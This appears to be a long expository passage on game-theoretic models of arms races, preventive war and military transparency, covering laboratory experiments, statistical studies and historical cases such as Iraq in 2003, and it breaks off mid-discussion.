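The two states would be safer if both made their systems less sensitive, but they would struggle to verify an agreement to do so. An inspector can examine a radar, but the risk also depends on how long officers are ordered to wait before treating a warning as real. Schelling suggests that states focus on what they can observe. A richer state might gain by buying its rival a better warning system, because it would have less to fear from the rival's mistakes.

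### How small doubts spread

In Schelling's first model, both states know how likely the other is to attack irrationally. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) instead studies states that are unsure of each other's motives, and finds that a very small chance of facing an aggressive rival can make every state act aggressively.

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms loses d, and a state that arms alone gains a small amount, μ. Each state also has its own cost of arming, which may include moral or political objections, and only the state itself knows this cost. If it thinks its rival will arm with probability p, it arms when its cost is below

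(1 − p)μ + pd.

Suppose that d is 12, μ is 0.5, and every cost between 0 and 10 is equally likely. A state with a cost below 0.5 will arm whatever its rival does, and 5% of possible rivals have costs that low. But a 5% chance of facing an armed rival leads any state with a cost below about 1.1 to arm too. The chance that a rival arms is therefore at least 11%, which leads states with costs up to about 1.7 to arm. Repeating the calculation raises the chance to 17%, 25%, 34% and so on, until it reaches 100% after nine rounds. Both states then arm for certain, although in most cases both would have preferred that neither did.

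This happens when F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the chance that a state's cost is c or less. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It holds when every step has enough states for the fear to spread to the next step.

Suppose instead that 5% of states would arm regardless but all the others have costs between 5 and 10. A 5% risk does not justify arming at such costs, so the chain stops at once and peaceful states can stay unarmed. They might still all arm if each expected the others to, but this outcome is no longer inevitable. The danger therefore depends more on how many states would arm in response to a small risk than on how many would arm regardless.

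Openness on one side can also stop the chain. If everyone knew that one state's cost of arming was above about 1.1, that state could safely stay unarmed as long as its rival would arm only if the rival was one of the aggressive 5%. The rival, knowing this, would have no defensive reason to arm. But an inventory of weapons would establish neither this cost nor a state's tolerance for losses.

### When talk helps

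If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement has no effect in Fearon's bargaining model, but it can have one in Baliga and Sjöström's. In their model, all states want their rival to stay unarmed, but many also want to match its choice, arming if it arms and staying unarmed if it does not.

Suppose each state calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to arm. In one equilibrium, the most aggressive states call themselves doves, because they will arm anyway and want their rivals not to. States with a high cost of arming also call themselves doves, but truthfully. The states in between care most about matching their rival's choice, so they call themselves hawks, which removes any doubt about what the rival will do.

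If both states call themselves hawks, neither arms, because each knows that the other is not one of the most aggressive. If one calls itself a hawk and the other a dove, both arm. If both call themselves doves, the reluctant states stay unarmed and the most aggressive ones arm. The states in between call themselves hawks, which leaves a gap among the doves that stops fear from spreading.

With the numbers above, the article's formulas imply that both states stay unarmed about 43% of the time if they can talk, and never if they can't. If μ were 0.05, so that only 0.5% of states would arm regardless, the figure with talk would be 71%. But a reluctant state sometimes trusts an aggressive one and stays unarmed while its rival arms. Baliga and Sjöström cite the 1935 naval agreement, in which Germany promised to keep its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. They describe Hitler's approach as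 an insincere dovish strategy, since he signed treaties he did not intend to respect.

Baliga and Sjöström suggest that their model can also describe a decision to attack, but only if the advantage of striking first is not too large. If a state would want to strike even a rival it knew to be peaceful, reassurance cannot stop it. They add that when an imperfect warning system causes the problem, talk cannot solve it, because a sincere promise does not prevent a false alarm. A government that wants to calm a rival by talking therefore has to know whether the rival doubts the government's motives or its control over its forces.

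### Weapons that deter and weapons that destabilise

More destructive weapons make war worse for both sides. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008, final version 2010), Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that this makes peace safer if the two states are certain of each other's assessment of the situation, but may not if they are uncertain.

In their model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to keep the peace or attack. If both know exactly how much peace is worth, they can keep it as long as it is worth more than a successful surprise attack, which in the first-strike game means *a* > 0. The harm from suffering a surprise attack does not matter, because neither group expects one.

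In the case called strategic risk, each side has slightly different information about the value of peace. A state whose information leaves it indifferent between peace and attack thinks its rival's information is about as likely to be slightly worse as slightly better, so it sees roughly a 50% chance that the rival will attack. Peace therefore survives only if states are willing to wait at a 50% risk of attack, which requires a > b − c.

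The first-strike game fails this test because its limit is only 33%. Two states that both knew the costs exactly could keep the peace, but even tiny differences between their assessments would destroy it. Known locations make the test harder to pass.

The next table shows why adding weapons can have opposite effects. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Weapons on both sides | Cost of striking first | Cost of waiting while rival strikes | Cost when both strike | Limit |
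|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 5 | 10 | 6 | 56% |
| More | 6 | 16 | 8 | 43% |
| Enough to destroy both sides whoever strikes first | 40 | 42 | 41 | 98% |

A surprise attack is less attractive in itself in the second row than in the first. But suffering one is also much worse, and the limit falls below 50%. In the third row, striking first gains almost nothing, so fear no longer gives either side much reason to attack.

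Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this may help explain why many people credit nuclear weapons with preventing direct fighting in the Cold War but blame semi-automatic weapons for fuelling civil wars in Africa. Both views can be right in the model, but it is not a test of whether fear of surprise attack caused those civil wars.

They also find that unequal strength can make peace easier under strategic risk, because a much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker one gains little by launching one. The weaker state still needs enough weapons to deter an unprovoked attack. A power shift may therefore weaken the motive for pre-emptive attack while creating a motive for preventive war.

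### Offence, defence and the range of possible bargains

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis argued that how dangerous this fear is depends largely on whether attackers have an advantage over defenders and whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

The first-strike game shows why a defensive advantage helps. If better defences reduced a state's loss from 10 to 7 when it waits and its rival strikes, the limit would rise from 33% to 67%. Being able to recognise defensive preparations also helps, because a state can then protect itself without making its rival think an attack is more likely.

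Baliga and Sjöström recount Jervis's explanation of 1914, in which each continental power believed that whoever struck first would gain a major military advantage. Even a country that preferred peace could not safely wait for its rivals to make their intentions clear.

Labeling weapons as offensive or defensive in the usual way can mislead. Schelling calls a weapon "profoundly defensive" if it can only kill people and cannot damage the rival's striking force, because its owner gains nothing by using it first. But an accurate missile that can destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to attack early. He even argues that a state should welcome its rival's missile submarines if they are hard to find, because a rival that does not fear for its forces has less reason to strike in a panic.

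Defensive weapons can also make peace harder to sustain if only one side has them. In a separate paper on the subject, Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that such weapons limit the other side's ability to retaliate. This weakens the threat that discouraged a surprise attack.

Fearon showed that an advantage to striking first narrows the bargaining range. In the earlier example, where war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, the range for A's share runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose that A's 60% chance of winning becomes 65% if it strikes first and 55% if B does. A can now expect 0.55 from attacking first, so it will accept no less. B can expect 0.35 from attacking first, so it will let A have no more than 0.65. The range now runs from 0.55 to 0.65, which is half as wide as before.

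In general, if A wins with probability p_F when it strikes first and p_S when B does, the width of the range is

c_A + c_B − (p_F − p_S).

In the example, the range disappears once striking first instead of second improves A's chances by 20 percentage points. The two states would still prefer many peaceful splits to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to one. Even when some range remains, narrowing it makes misjudgments of strength more dangerous, because a smaller error can push an offer outside it.

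### Revealing readiness and revealing targets

Disclosure can lower a rival's estimate of p by providing evidence that a state is not preparing an attack. But it can also lower the threshold p must exceed for the rival to strike first, by revealing where the state's vulnerable forces are.

Schelling drew the first of these lessons from President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955, which would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. A state that is not planning a surprise attack should want other states to know that, even though it has good reasons to keep many other military secrets.

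He also saw that the same inspections could reveal too much. Once missiles are accurate enough to destroy any target whose position is known, a state may have to protect its forces by moving or hiding them, and continuous inspection would give away their positions. Inspectors might also notice temporary weaknesses. Hurricane winds once immobilised a very large part of the American B-36 bomber force, then the country's main means of retaliation. If the Soviet Union had known exactly when this happened, it would have known that it had a few days to attack.

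Suppose that in the first-strike game each state thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will attack. Both wait, because a state strikes only if it puts that chance above a limit of 33%. If they exchange only lists of locations, the limit falls to 11% and both strike. If inspectors also show that neither side is preparing an attack, and this lowers the estimated risk to 5%, both wait again.

But evidence that bombers are on the ground may be out of date within hours, while a list of fixed sites stays accurate for years. If the inspectors leave, the estimated risk may return to 20% while the limit stays at 11%. A state that declares where its fixed sites are therefore needs a way to keep reassuring the other side, especially during a crisis.

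Revealing locations does less harm when an attacker would have to hit very many targets. Schelling imagines a state that needs at least 100 of its missiles to survive a first strike. Each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to bring the survivors below 100. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Limiting both sides to a small number of missiles could therefore make a first strike more tempting.

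Schelling also distinguishes inspections that catch a guilty state from inspections that let an innocent one prove its innocence. A state planning a surprise attack will hide its preparations, so inspectors have to search for them. But if a false alarm has brought two states close to war, both want the truth to be known and may volunteer evidence that they would normally withhold. For example, aircraft that usually avoid the rival's radar could fly within its range so that the rival can see them turn back.

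Because there would be little time to arrange this once a crisis had begun, Schelling recommends giving inspection systems more capacity than their everyday work requires. He suggests that inspectors monitoring a nuclear test ban should also have the mobility, equipment and communications to help each side show that it is not attacking. In normal times, each state could limit what the inspectors see of its vulnerable forces, then let them see more if its rival began to fear an attack.

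## Laboratory experiments on power shifts and first strikes

The bargaining models assume perfectly rational players and often predict either certain war or certain peace. Several researchers have tested these predictions by paying students to play the games. In a laboratory, they can set the size of a power shift and control what each player knows, which nobody can do with governments.

### Fighting before power shifts

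In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model of preventive war on 72 students. In every round, pairs of players divided a resource worth 1 point. The rising player proposed a split, and the declining player accepted it or fought. A fight took 0.2 points from each player and gave the winner the whole resource for all remaining rounds. The rising player had a 30% chance of winning in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on, and both players knew this.

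After each round, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue, with a 70% chance of another round for half of the students and a 30% chance for the other half. At 70%, the declining player could expect 2.13 points from fighting at once but only 1.56 from waiting, even if it got the whole resource in the first round. Fearon's model therefore predicts that the declining player will always fight. At 30%, the model predicts that the player will accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

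Once the students had some experience, declining players fought in the first round 63% of the time when the game was likely to continue and 51% of the time when it was not. The difference was in the predicted direction, but it was statistically weak (p = 0.08 in a one-tailed test) and much smaller than the theory implies. The difference was clearer when the declining player received an offer of at least half the resource, with rates of 61% and 45%.

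McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found the same pattern in a different game, where players could not make enforceable agreements about arms. The players were more likely to choose destructive conflict when the future mattered more.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran a larger set of experiments with 470 students in Nanjing. Each game had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought for all 20 tokens. In the main version, the declining player had an 80% chance of winning in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens, so an early fight was worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 tokens in the first stage, and nothing obliged it to offer more later.

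The rising player could never start a fight, so the other player had no reason to fear an attack. The students played 20 rounds, usually with a new partner each time.

| Version of the game | Theory predicts | Early fights, all offers | Early fights after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | War | 57% | 47% |
| Smaller shift (first-stage chance of 70% instead of 80%) | Peace | 41% | 25% |
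| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44% | Not comparable |
| Players can chat before each round | War | 29% | 23% |
| Same partner in every round | War | 37% | 33% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 72% | 65% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 27% | 8% |

A smaller power shift, binding offers and a higher cost of war all made fighting less common, as the theory predicts. But the outcome was often the opposite of the one the theory predicts, whether that was war or peace.

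The incentives explain part of this. In the main version, a player with declining power who turned down 10 tokens to fight gained one token on average, worth about three US cents, and took a 20% risk of losing the fight. A cautious player might reasonably have taken the 10 tokens. When Abbink and colleagues changed the cost of fighting, the incentives differed more between versions, and so did the results.

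Fairness also seems to have mattered. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an early fight was worth only 7 to the declining player, who should therefore have accepted any first offer above 7. Many declining players fought unless they were offered 10, half of the total. Rising players learned to offer 10 almost every time, and early fights nearly disappeared in the later rounds.

Binding offers should have removed the commitment problem. But rising players promised fewer than 11 tokens in 42% of games, and declining players fought in 60% of those games. Even when the promise was large enough, declining players fought 32% of the time.

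### Talk and private information

Two minutes of free conversation before each round halved the rate of early fights, a larger effect than the theory allows. In every version without binding offers, the rising player announced what it planned to offer in the second stage. These announcements made no difference, as one would expect of promises the player could break without penalty.

Players often used the conversation to agree on an equal division. Some settled on 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, which requires no trust. Others settled on 5 in each stage. A first offer of 5 led to a fight 66% of the time in the main version but only 31% when players could talk. Accepting such an offer makes little sense unless the declining player trusts the rising one to offer another 5 after the shift. Conversation therefore seems to have made players believe some promises that would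 not be credible in the models. It is much less certain that a government would trust a rival on this basis, because the stakes would be far higher.

In both Tingley's experiment and the Nanjing one, players knew the size and timing of the power shift. The results are good evidence that people will fight over a visible shift, but neither experiment tested whether hiding it would lead to more or less fighting.

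Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, varied both the commitment problem and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased fighting, but when power was about to shift, private information made no significant difference to how often players fought. This is the most direct laboratory support for the claim that openness does little to prevent a war over a shift that is coming anyway. It is still a null result, so private information may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

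### Visible and hidden weapons

Meirowitz and Sartori's model differs from Debs and Monteiro's on what happens when a state's rival can see it arming. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) ran an experiment that varied whether players could see their rivals arming. They paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds.

In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could spend AU$1 on one "rocket" that worked from the next round on. A player could also strike for AU$1.50. A strike succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets than the victim. If they had the same number, it destroyed both, and if the attacker had fewer, it destroyed only the attacker. A player who was destroyed lost all earnings from past rounds and 90% of earnings from future rounds, and could no longer strike.

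In one version, both players always saw how many rockets the other had. In another, they never did.

| | Visible rockets | Hidden rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of players | 29 | 29 |
| Pairs with a strike | 13 (45%) | 3 (10%) |
| Pairs in which one player got ahead | 17 | 16 |
| Strikes by a player who was ahead | 13 | 0 |
| Average spending on rockets per player | AU$7.22 | AU$7.60 |

Strikes were more than four times as common when players could see each other's rockets, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). When rockets were visible, players struck only when they knew they were ahead, and nine of the thirteen attackers did so as soon as they gained the lead. When rockets were hidden, players were ahead about as often but did not know it. All three strikes in that version hit an equally armed rival and destroyed both players, and one of the attackers later said the strike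 had been a mistake.

Making rockets visible did not reduce arming either. Average spending was about the same in both versions, although early strikes cut short many of the arms races in the visible version. Among pairs that stayed at peace, players spent AU$10.38 each when rockets were visible and AU$7.96 when they were hidden. Abbink and colleagues treat this comparison as suggestive, because the pairs that stayed at peace may have differed in other ways.

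These results are weaker evidence against the idea that transparency prevents war than they seem. Secrecy discouraged attacks in this game because striking an equal or stronger rival was suicidal, and a player who could not see the other's rockets could not rule out that the rival was at least as strong. A deterrer considering an attack on an unfinished weapons programme may be much stronger than the target, whatever the target is hiding. It can also strike before the new weapons are ready, whereas a player in the experiment who saw an equally armed rival buying rockets could not stop it without being destroyed too.

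### When one side starts ahead

Another version of the rocket game is closer to the hidden-investment model. One player in each of 30 pairs began with half a rocket, and both players could see all the weapons. The leader could safely strike at once. It could also, more cheaply, buy one rocket in the first round, which would keep it ahead whatever its rival did, and then strike only if the rival armed. A rival that understood this would have had no reason to arm, so peace was possible, as in Debs and Monteiro's model with perfect detection.

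The players did arm less. They spent an average of AU$2.43 each, and even those in peaceful pairs spent only AU$3.17. But one player struck the other in 21 of the 30 pairs, or 70%. Nine leaders struck in the first round, before their rivals could have obtained any rockets. Eight struck later, five of them after the rival had bought at least one rocket. In the other four pairs with a strike, the leader neither armed nor attacked in the first round, and the rival overtook it and eventually destroyed it.

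Small leads seem to have contributed to the strikes. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart, so the weaker player could overtake the stronger in a single round. Seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This fits Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument that inequality can help preserve peace when the stronger side has little to fear. It also suggests that a narrow lead may be more dangerous than either equality or a wide lead.

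Visible arming therefore did not bring peace even when one player was able to punish it. Abbink and colleagues did not run this version with hidden rockets, so we cannot tell whether secrecy would have helped or hurt. They also compared only complete openness with complete secrecy, so they did not test Debs and Monteiro's most distinctive prediction, which is that between these extremes, better detection should do little until it reaches a threshold.

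An experimenter could test this by letting one player arm secretly, giving the other a known chance of finding out, and letting that other player strike before the weapons work. Raising the chance of detection in steps would show whether arming and attacks suddenly stop. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

### Fear, spite and trade

Nobody could make money by striking in the rocket game. Players who cared only about money would not strike in the last round, so they would not need rockets in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. The theory therefore predicts no weapons and no attacks, whether rockets are visible or hidden. But this prediction holds only if each player is confident that the other reasons the same way.

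Many players evidently were not. In a survey afterwards, 82% of those who had bought rockets in the two versions with an equal start said they wanted insurance or security against being attacked. Fewer than 5% said they had armed to attack. In an earlier game by Klaus Abbink and Thomas de Haan, either player could strike first and so protect themselves from the other. Abbink and colleagues report that up to 80% of players attacked, although they gained no money by doing so.

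Fear does not explain every strike. When rockets were visible, three players attacked in the last round even though their rivals no longer threatened them. Abbink and colleagues suggest that they may have acted out of spite. In Baliga and Sjöström's arms-race model, even a few aggressive players can make everyone arm.

Trade made attacks much less common. In another version, one player again began half a rocket ahead, but the two could also share AU$7 in each round if they agreed how to divide it. A strike ended this trade permanently. Strikes occurred in 7 of 26 pairs (27%), compared with 70% without trade. Players nearly always split the money equally, and the better-armed ones gained little or nothing extra from their weapons. But players did not spend significantly less on rockets, so trade seems to have reduced the temptation to attack without removing the desire to arm for protection.

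### From students to governments

The students played for small sums, earning an average of about US$10 in Nanjing and about US$24 at Monash. The small stakes are only a limited problem, because the models depend on how the payoffs from war and peace compare, not on how large they are. If people do not follow the predicted reasoning with a few dollars at stake, defenders of the theory need another explanation for why governments would.

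Small stakes can still distort the results. A student can reject an unfair offer at a cost of a few cents, while a government that did the same might lose thousands of soldiers, so the experiments may exaggerate how often states would fight over fairness. They may also make attacks too easy, because subjects only wipe out a stranger's earnings and do not kill anyone. The differences between versions of a game are therefore more informative than the rates themselves. The 45% strike rate with visible rockets, for example, is not an estimate of how often an open arms race would end in war.

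Governments also decide differently from students, since they have advisers and intelligence agencies. Abbink and colleagues suggest that such expertise might bring governments closer to the peaceful outcome the theory predicts, but add that even a slight doubt about whether the other side is fully rational can change what a rational player should do. Tingley considers it an open question whether results from students apply to political leaders.

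Practice may be another important difference between laboratory players and governments. The difference that the model predicts between Tingley's two groups grew once players had experience of the game. In Nanjing, declining players became more likely over time to fight when the first offer was too low. A government deciding whether to launch a preventive war usually has little or no practice with that decision, so the early rounds, when players tended to follow the theory less closely, may be a better guide to its behaviour.

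## Statistical studies of power shifts, preventive attacks and satellite surveillance

Studies of historical records examine the choices of real governments, so they don't depend on students behaving like governments. But researchers often struggle to find out what each government knew about its rival.

### How often power shifts quickly

In the models of visible power shifts, slow growth can cause war, but a large, sudden shift is more dangerous. Debs and Monteiro counted the times between 1816 and 2007 when the relative power of major powers at peace changed by more than 10% in a single year.

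| Measure of power | Yearly shifts above 10% | Share of all pairs, counted once per year |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and population | 5 | 0.25% |
| Military personnel and spending | 111 | 5.45% |

Fast shifts were about 22 times as common in the military measures. This supports Debs and Monteiro's claim that most large and rapid shifts are endogenous. If they are right, rivals could in principle deter most such shifts by detecting them early and threatening to attack.

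The counts use the Composite Index of National Capability, which comes from an academic data project called the Correlates of War. The index averages a country's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. If a country with 6% of each doubles its share of military spending to 12%, its score rises from 6% to 7%, an increase of one sixth. A government can do this in a year or two, which is too short a time to double its population.

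The index is a crude measure of strength. It gives more weight to size than to quality, and by the early 2000s it ranked China above the United States, whose armed forces were far more capable. It also leaves out nuclear weapons, so a country's first bomb does not change its score. A large stock of AI chips would appear mainly as energy consumption, so it would count as economic growth under Debs and Monteiro's division, even if a government had bought the chips for military use.

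Some of the 111 military shifts may also have been harmless. For example, armies shrink quickly after a war, which changes relative power without anyone deciding to arm. A 10% change in an index of resources also does not mean a 10-point change in the chance of winning. The counts are therefore better evidence about where fast shifts come from than about how often they are dangerous.

### Whether expected shifts lead to war

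If states fight to prevent power shifts, wars should be more common when one state has reason to fear another's growth. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, noted that nobody had tested this in a general statistical study. He defined the preventive motive in measurable terms and found that it was often present when states went to war, but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

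These findings are compatible, because a motive that is common before wars may be just as common in peacetime. If one state in a pair was declining in 40% of the years when war broke out and in 40% of the years when it did not, knowing about the decline would not help predict war. Historians who study only wars can easily miss this.

Lemke's result may also reflect how hard the preventive motive is to measure. Leaders act on the future they expect, and a successful preventive war stops that future from happening. Suppose a state would have doubled its strength in five years, but its rival attacks in the second year and ends its growth. A researcher who looks only at how strong the state became will find a war but no power shift.

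In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, Bell and Johnson (2015) tried to solve this problem with a statistical model that forecasts each state's future power. Consistent with Fearon's model, they found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it.

Bell and Johnson's result probably deserves more weight than Lemke's, because expected power is closer than observed power to what the theory describes. But a statistical forecast is only a substitute for what leaders believed. Leaders may have been less sure of the future than the forecast implies, and in *Peaceful Uncertainty* that uncertainty makes them less likely to attack. A forecast based on recorded power also works best for growth that outsiders could see coming, and would miss a secret weapons programme. Bell and Johnson's finding therefore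 supports the models of visible shifts but is weak evidence about hidden investment.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a better test of how states respond to a decision to arm. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collected cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. It found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking if the two had fought before, if the state with the programme was highly authoritarian, and if the two had different foreign policy interests.

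Their estimated coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. A result this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.005), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. In 2020, Fox and colleagues got the same coefficient from the original data and code, which makes a calculation error unlikely but does not test the result on new cases.

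Fuhrmann's later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. All but a handful happened during wars already under way, such as the Iran-Iraq War. The chapter also describes several plans that governments dropped, including Indian plans to strike Pakistan and American plans to strike China. None of the states attacked was a democracy, although democracies such as Britain, France and India built nuclear weapons.

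It is less clear how much fear of the consequences deters attacks. An earlier version of the study, a 2009 discussion paper by Fuhrmann and Kreps, found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred states from attacking. But Fuhrmann's chapter describes American officials deciding against bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and India holding back partly because it feared condemnation.

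One possible explanation is that a government that feels threatened may plan an attack regardless of the cost, and weigh the cost mostly when it decides whether to carry out the plan or drop it. A study that covers both attacks and serious plans would then find a strong effect of threat and a weak effect of cost. This matters for the model of hidden investment, in which the prospect of an attack deters arming only if the target believes the deterrer would accept the cost of attacking.

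Inspections seem to reassure rivals least when an attack is most likely. Iraq's Osiraq reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981, was a civilian facility under international safeguards. Fuhrmann argues that states with a history of conflict tend to assume the worst about each other, so Israel still believed Iraq wanted the reactor for plutonium. In his study with Kreps, a history of conflict is also among the main predictors of attack.

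Fuhrmann also suggests that attackers are more likely to succeed against a programme with a single vital facility than against one with many. In 1991 some Iraqi facilities survived American bombing partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. This fits the concern that a list of locations helps an attacker. But Fuhrmann acknowledges that many of the factors relating to an attack's costs and chances of success were not statistically significant, so the evidence for these points comes from individual cases.

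### How rarely states strike out of fear

Pre-emptive attacks appear to be rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged only three to be pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. Two of the three, however, were among the deadliest wars of the period.

Reiter's explanation is that striking first harms a state politically, for example by losing it the support of allies. In the first-strike game, the greater this harm, the higher the risk of being attacked must be before a state strikes first.

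The count depends on judgements about motive. Many historians think that German leaders in 1914 also feared Russia's growing strength, which would make the First World War at least partly preventive. The low total is also weak evidence of what would happen if a new technology gave a much larger advantage to the side that struck first. The wars Reiter studied were mostly fought with armies that took days or weeks to mobilise, so a state that waited could usually still defend itself.

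### Spy satellites and serious disputes

The most direct statistical evidence on transparency comes from *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke 2021), which studied pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. Militarized disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did.

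In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Early and Gartzke explain that satellites, unlike most other means of spying, still work when the other side knows about them. A state can arrest a spy it discovers, but it has difficulty hiding an army from a satellite and might start a war by shooting the satellite down. A potential attacker therefore knows it has probably lost the advantage of surprise. The state with satellites can also worry less about a sudden attack, so it has less reason to strike pre-emptively.

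This is close to Schelling's argument for open skies. Early and Gartzke argue that an advantage that both sides can see, and that neither can easily remove, usually leads to concessions instead of war. If so, war may not be more likely when only the potential attacker has satellites, even though they help it find targets. The watched state may avoid war by giving up more in negotiations, so it has a good reason to dislike being watched.

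Alternative explanations are hard to rule out. For most of the period, nearly all the countries with reconnaissance satellites also had nuclear weapons, which could themselves have discouraged serious fighting. Early and Gartzke report that their result holds after accounting for material power, distance, alliances and ongoing rivalries. But few pairs of states had satellites and no nuclear weapons, so it would be hard to separate the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons, even with careful analysis.

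The study also fits some kinds of attack better than others. Israel's raid on Osiraq killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, according to Fuhrmann, probably too few deaths for the raid to be included in a study of high-casualty disputes. Satellites could make large invasions less common while making limited strikes on weapons facilities easier, and this study would detect only the first effect. Satellites also show tanks gathering near a border much better than they show what people are building inside a factory.

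Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Gartzke and Early applied their findings to the crisis in an article for Good Authority, a political science website. Satellites had made the Russian build-up obvious, and the two researchers thought that the size of the force needed to win without surprise could make President Putin hesitate. They also reported that a limited test suggested commercial satellite imagery reduced the risk of attack too, although such imagery had been widely available for only about the last decade of their data.

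Putin invaded Ukraine anyway. One war cannot refute a statistical tendency, but this one shows that a determined state may attack even when everyone can see it preparing. Gartzke and Early had warned that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why. After the invasion began, they pointed out that satellites also helped Ukrainian soldiers see where Russia was preparing to strike and organise their defences. Satellites may therefore make an attack less successful even if they don't prevent it.

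### Programmes and plans that leave no record

All of these studies are limited because successful threats leave little evidence. If a state never starts a weapons programme because it expects an attack, researchers have no programme to count.

Suppose 100 states could each start a programme so threatening that a rival would certainly attack it, and another 100 could each start one that a rival would tolerate. If detection is good, most of the first group will not start. Suppose five miscalculate, start anyway and are attacked, while all 100 in the second group arm in peace. A researcher would find 105 programmes and five attacks, and might conclude that arming carries about a 5% risk of attack. But the risk was 100% for the first group, and 95 of its states are missing from the data because that risk deterred them.

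The same problem can make transparency look harmful when it is not. In the earlier example of 300 disputes, the deterrer attacks every programme it detects but only half of those it misses, so a simple comparison of visible and hidden programmes would suggest that states are safer if they hide what they are building. Yet raising the detection probability there from 50% to 75% would end both the programmes and the attacks.

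Researchers also have incomplete records of what governments did in secret. A state may have begun a weapons programme and abandoned it without telling anyone. Most information about abandoned attacks comes from declassified documents, memoirs and later interviews. President Bush, for example, described in his memoirs how he turned down an Israeli request to bomb a Syrian reactor in 2007. Governments that keep their archives closed probably considered more attacks than anyone has recorded, which could distort comparisons between different kinds of attacker.

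A better test would include every state that could have started a weapons programme, whether or not it did, and examine what happened when its rivals became able to watch it more closely. The launch of a rival's first reconnaissance satellite would be a useful event to study because the watched state did not choose to become more visible. Early and Gartzke's study comes closest, but it measures violent disputes, not decisions to arm. There seems to be no published study, from before 2022 or since, that tests whether better surveillance stopped states from starting weapons programmes.

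## Historical cases of seen and unseen arms programmes

Archives can supply some of the evidence that statistics lack, because officials often wrote down what they knew about a rival and what they wanted to do about it. The four cases below differ in how much of a state's arms programme its rival could see.

| Case | What the rival could see | What was there | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Ambiguous traces | No active nuclear programme | Invasion |
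| Russia's army, 1914 | Nearly everything, including the completion date | A large expansion due by 1917 | War |
| Soviet missiles, 1957–1961 | Very little, then satellite photographs | A handful of missiles | No attack |
| China's bomb, 1961–1964 | The main sites, but not every detail | A weapon, tested in October 1964 | No attack |

### Iraq in 2003

In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, a post on The Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro (2013) use their model of hidden investment to explain the invasion. They argue that the United States invaded mainly to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have made Saddam Hussein safe from any outside attempt to remove him. After the easy victory of 1991, American officials expected a war to cost far less than deterring a nuclear Iraq. Debs and Monteiro attribute the timing to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made the Bush administration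 doubt that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time and fear that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists.

Debs and Monteiro connect this with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Cheney, that the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. In their model, a rational deterrer would attack on a 1% suspicion if the war would do it less than a hundredth of the harm that the war would prevent. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but it could have done heavy damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Because Washington already had few military options against it, a North Korean bomb would have changed less.

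Inspectors were meanwhile learning more about Iraq. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), its staff were confident by December 1998 that they had neutralised the nuclear weapons programme. They then left Iraq for four years, during which the agency could reach no conclusions from satellite images and other remote information. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. In January 2003, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that he had found no evidence of a revived programme and expected to give credible assurance within a few months that there was none (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003). According to a United Nations summary of the Council's meeting on 7 March, he still had no such evidence after three months of intrusive inspections. The United States invaded Iraq on 20 March.

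This timing fits poorly with Debs and Monteiro's model, in which better detection makes war less likely. But Washington also feared that it would fail to detect a later attempt.

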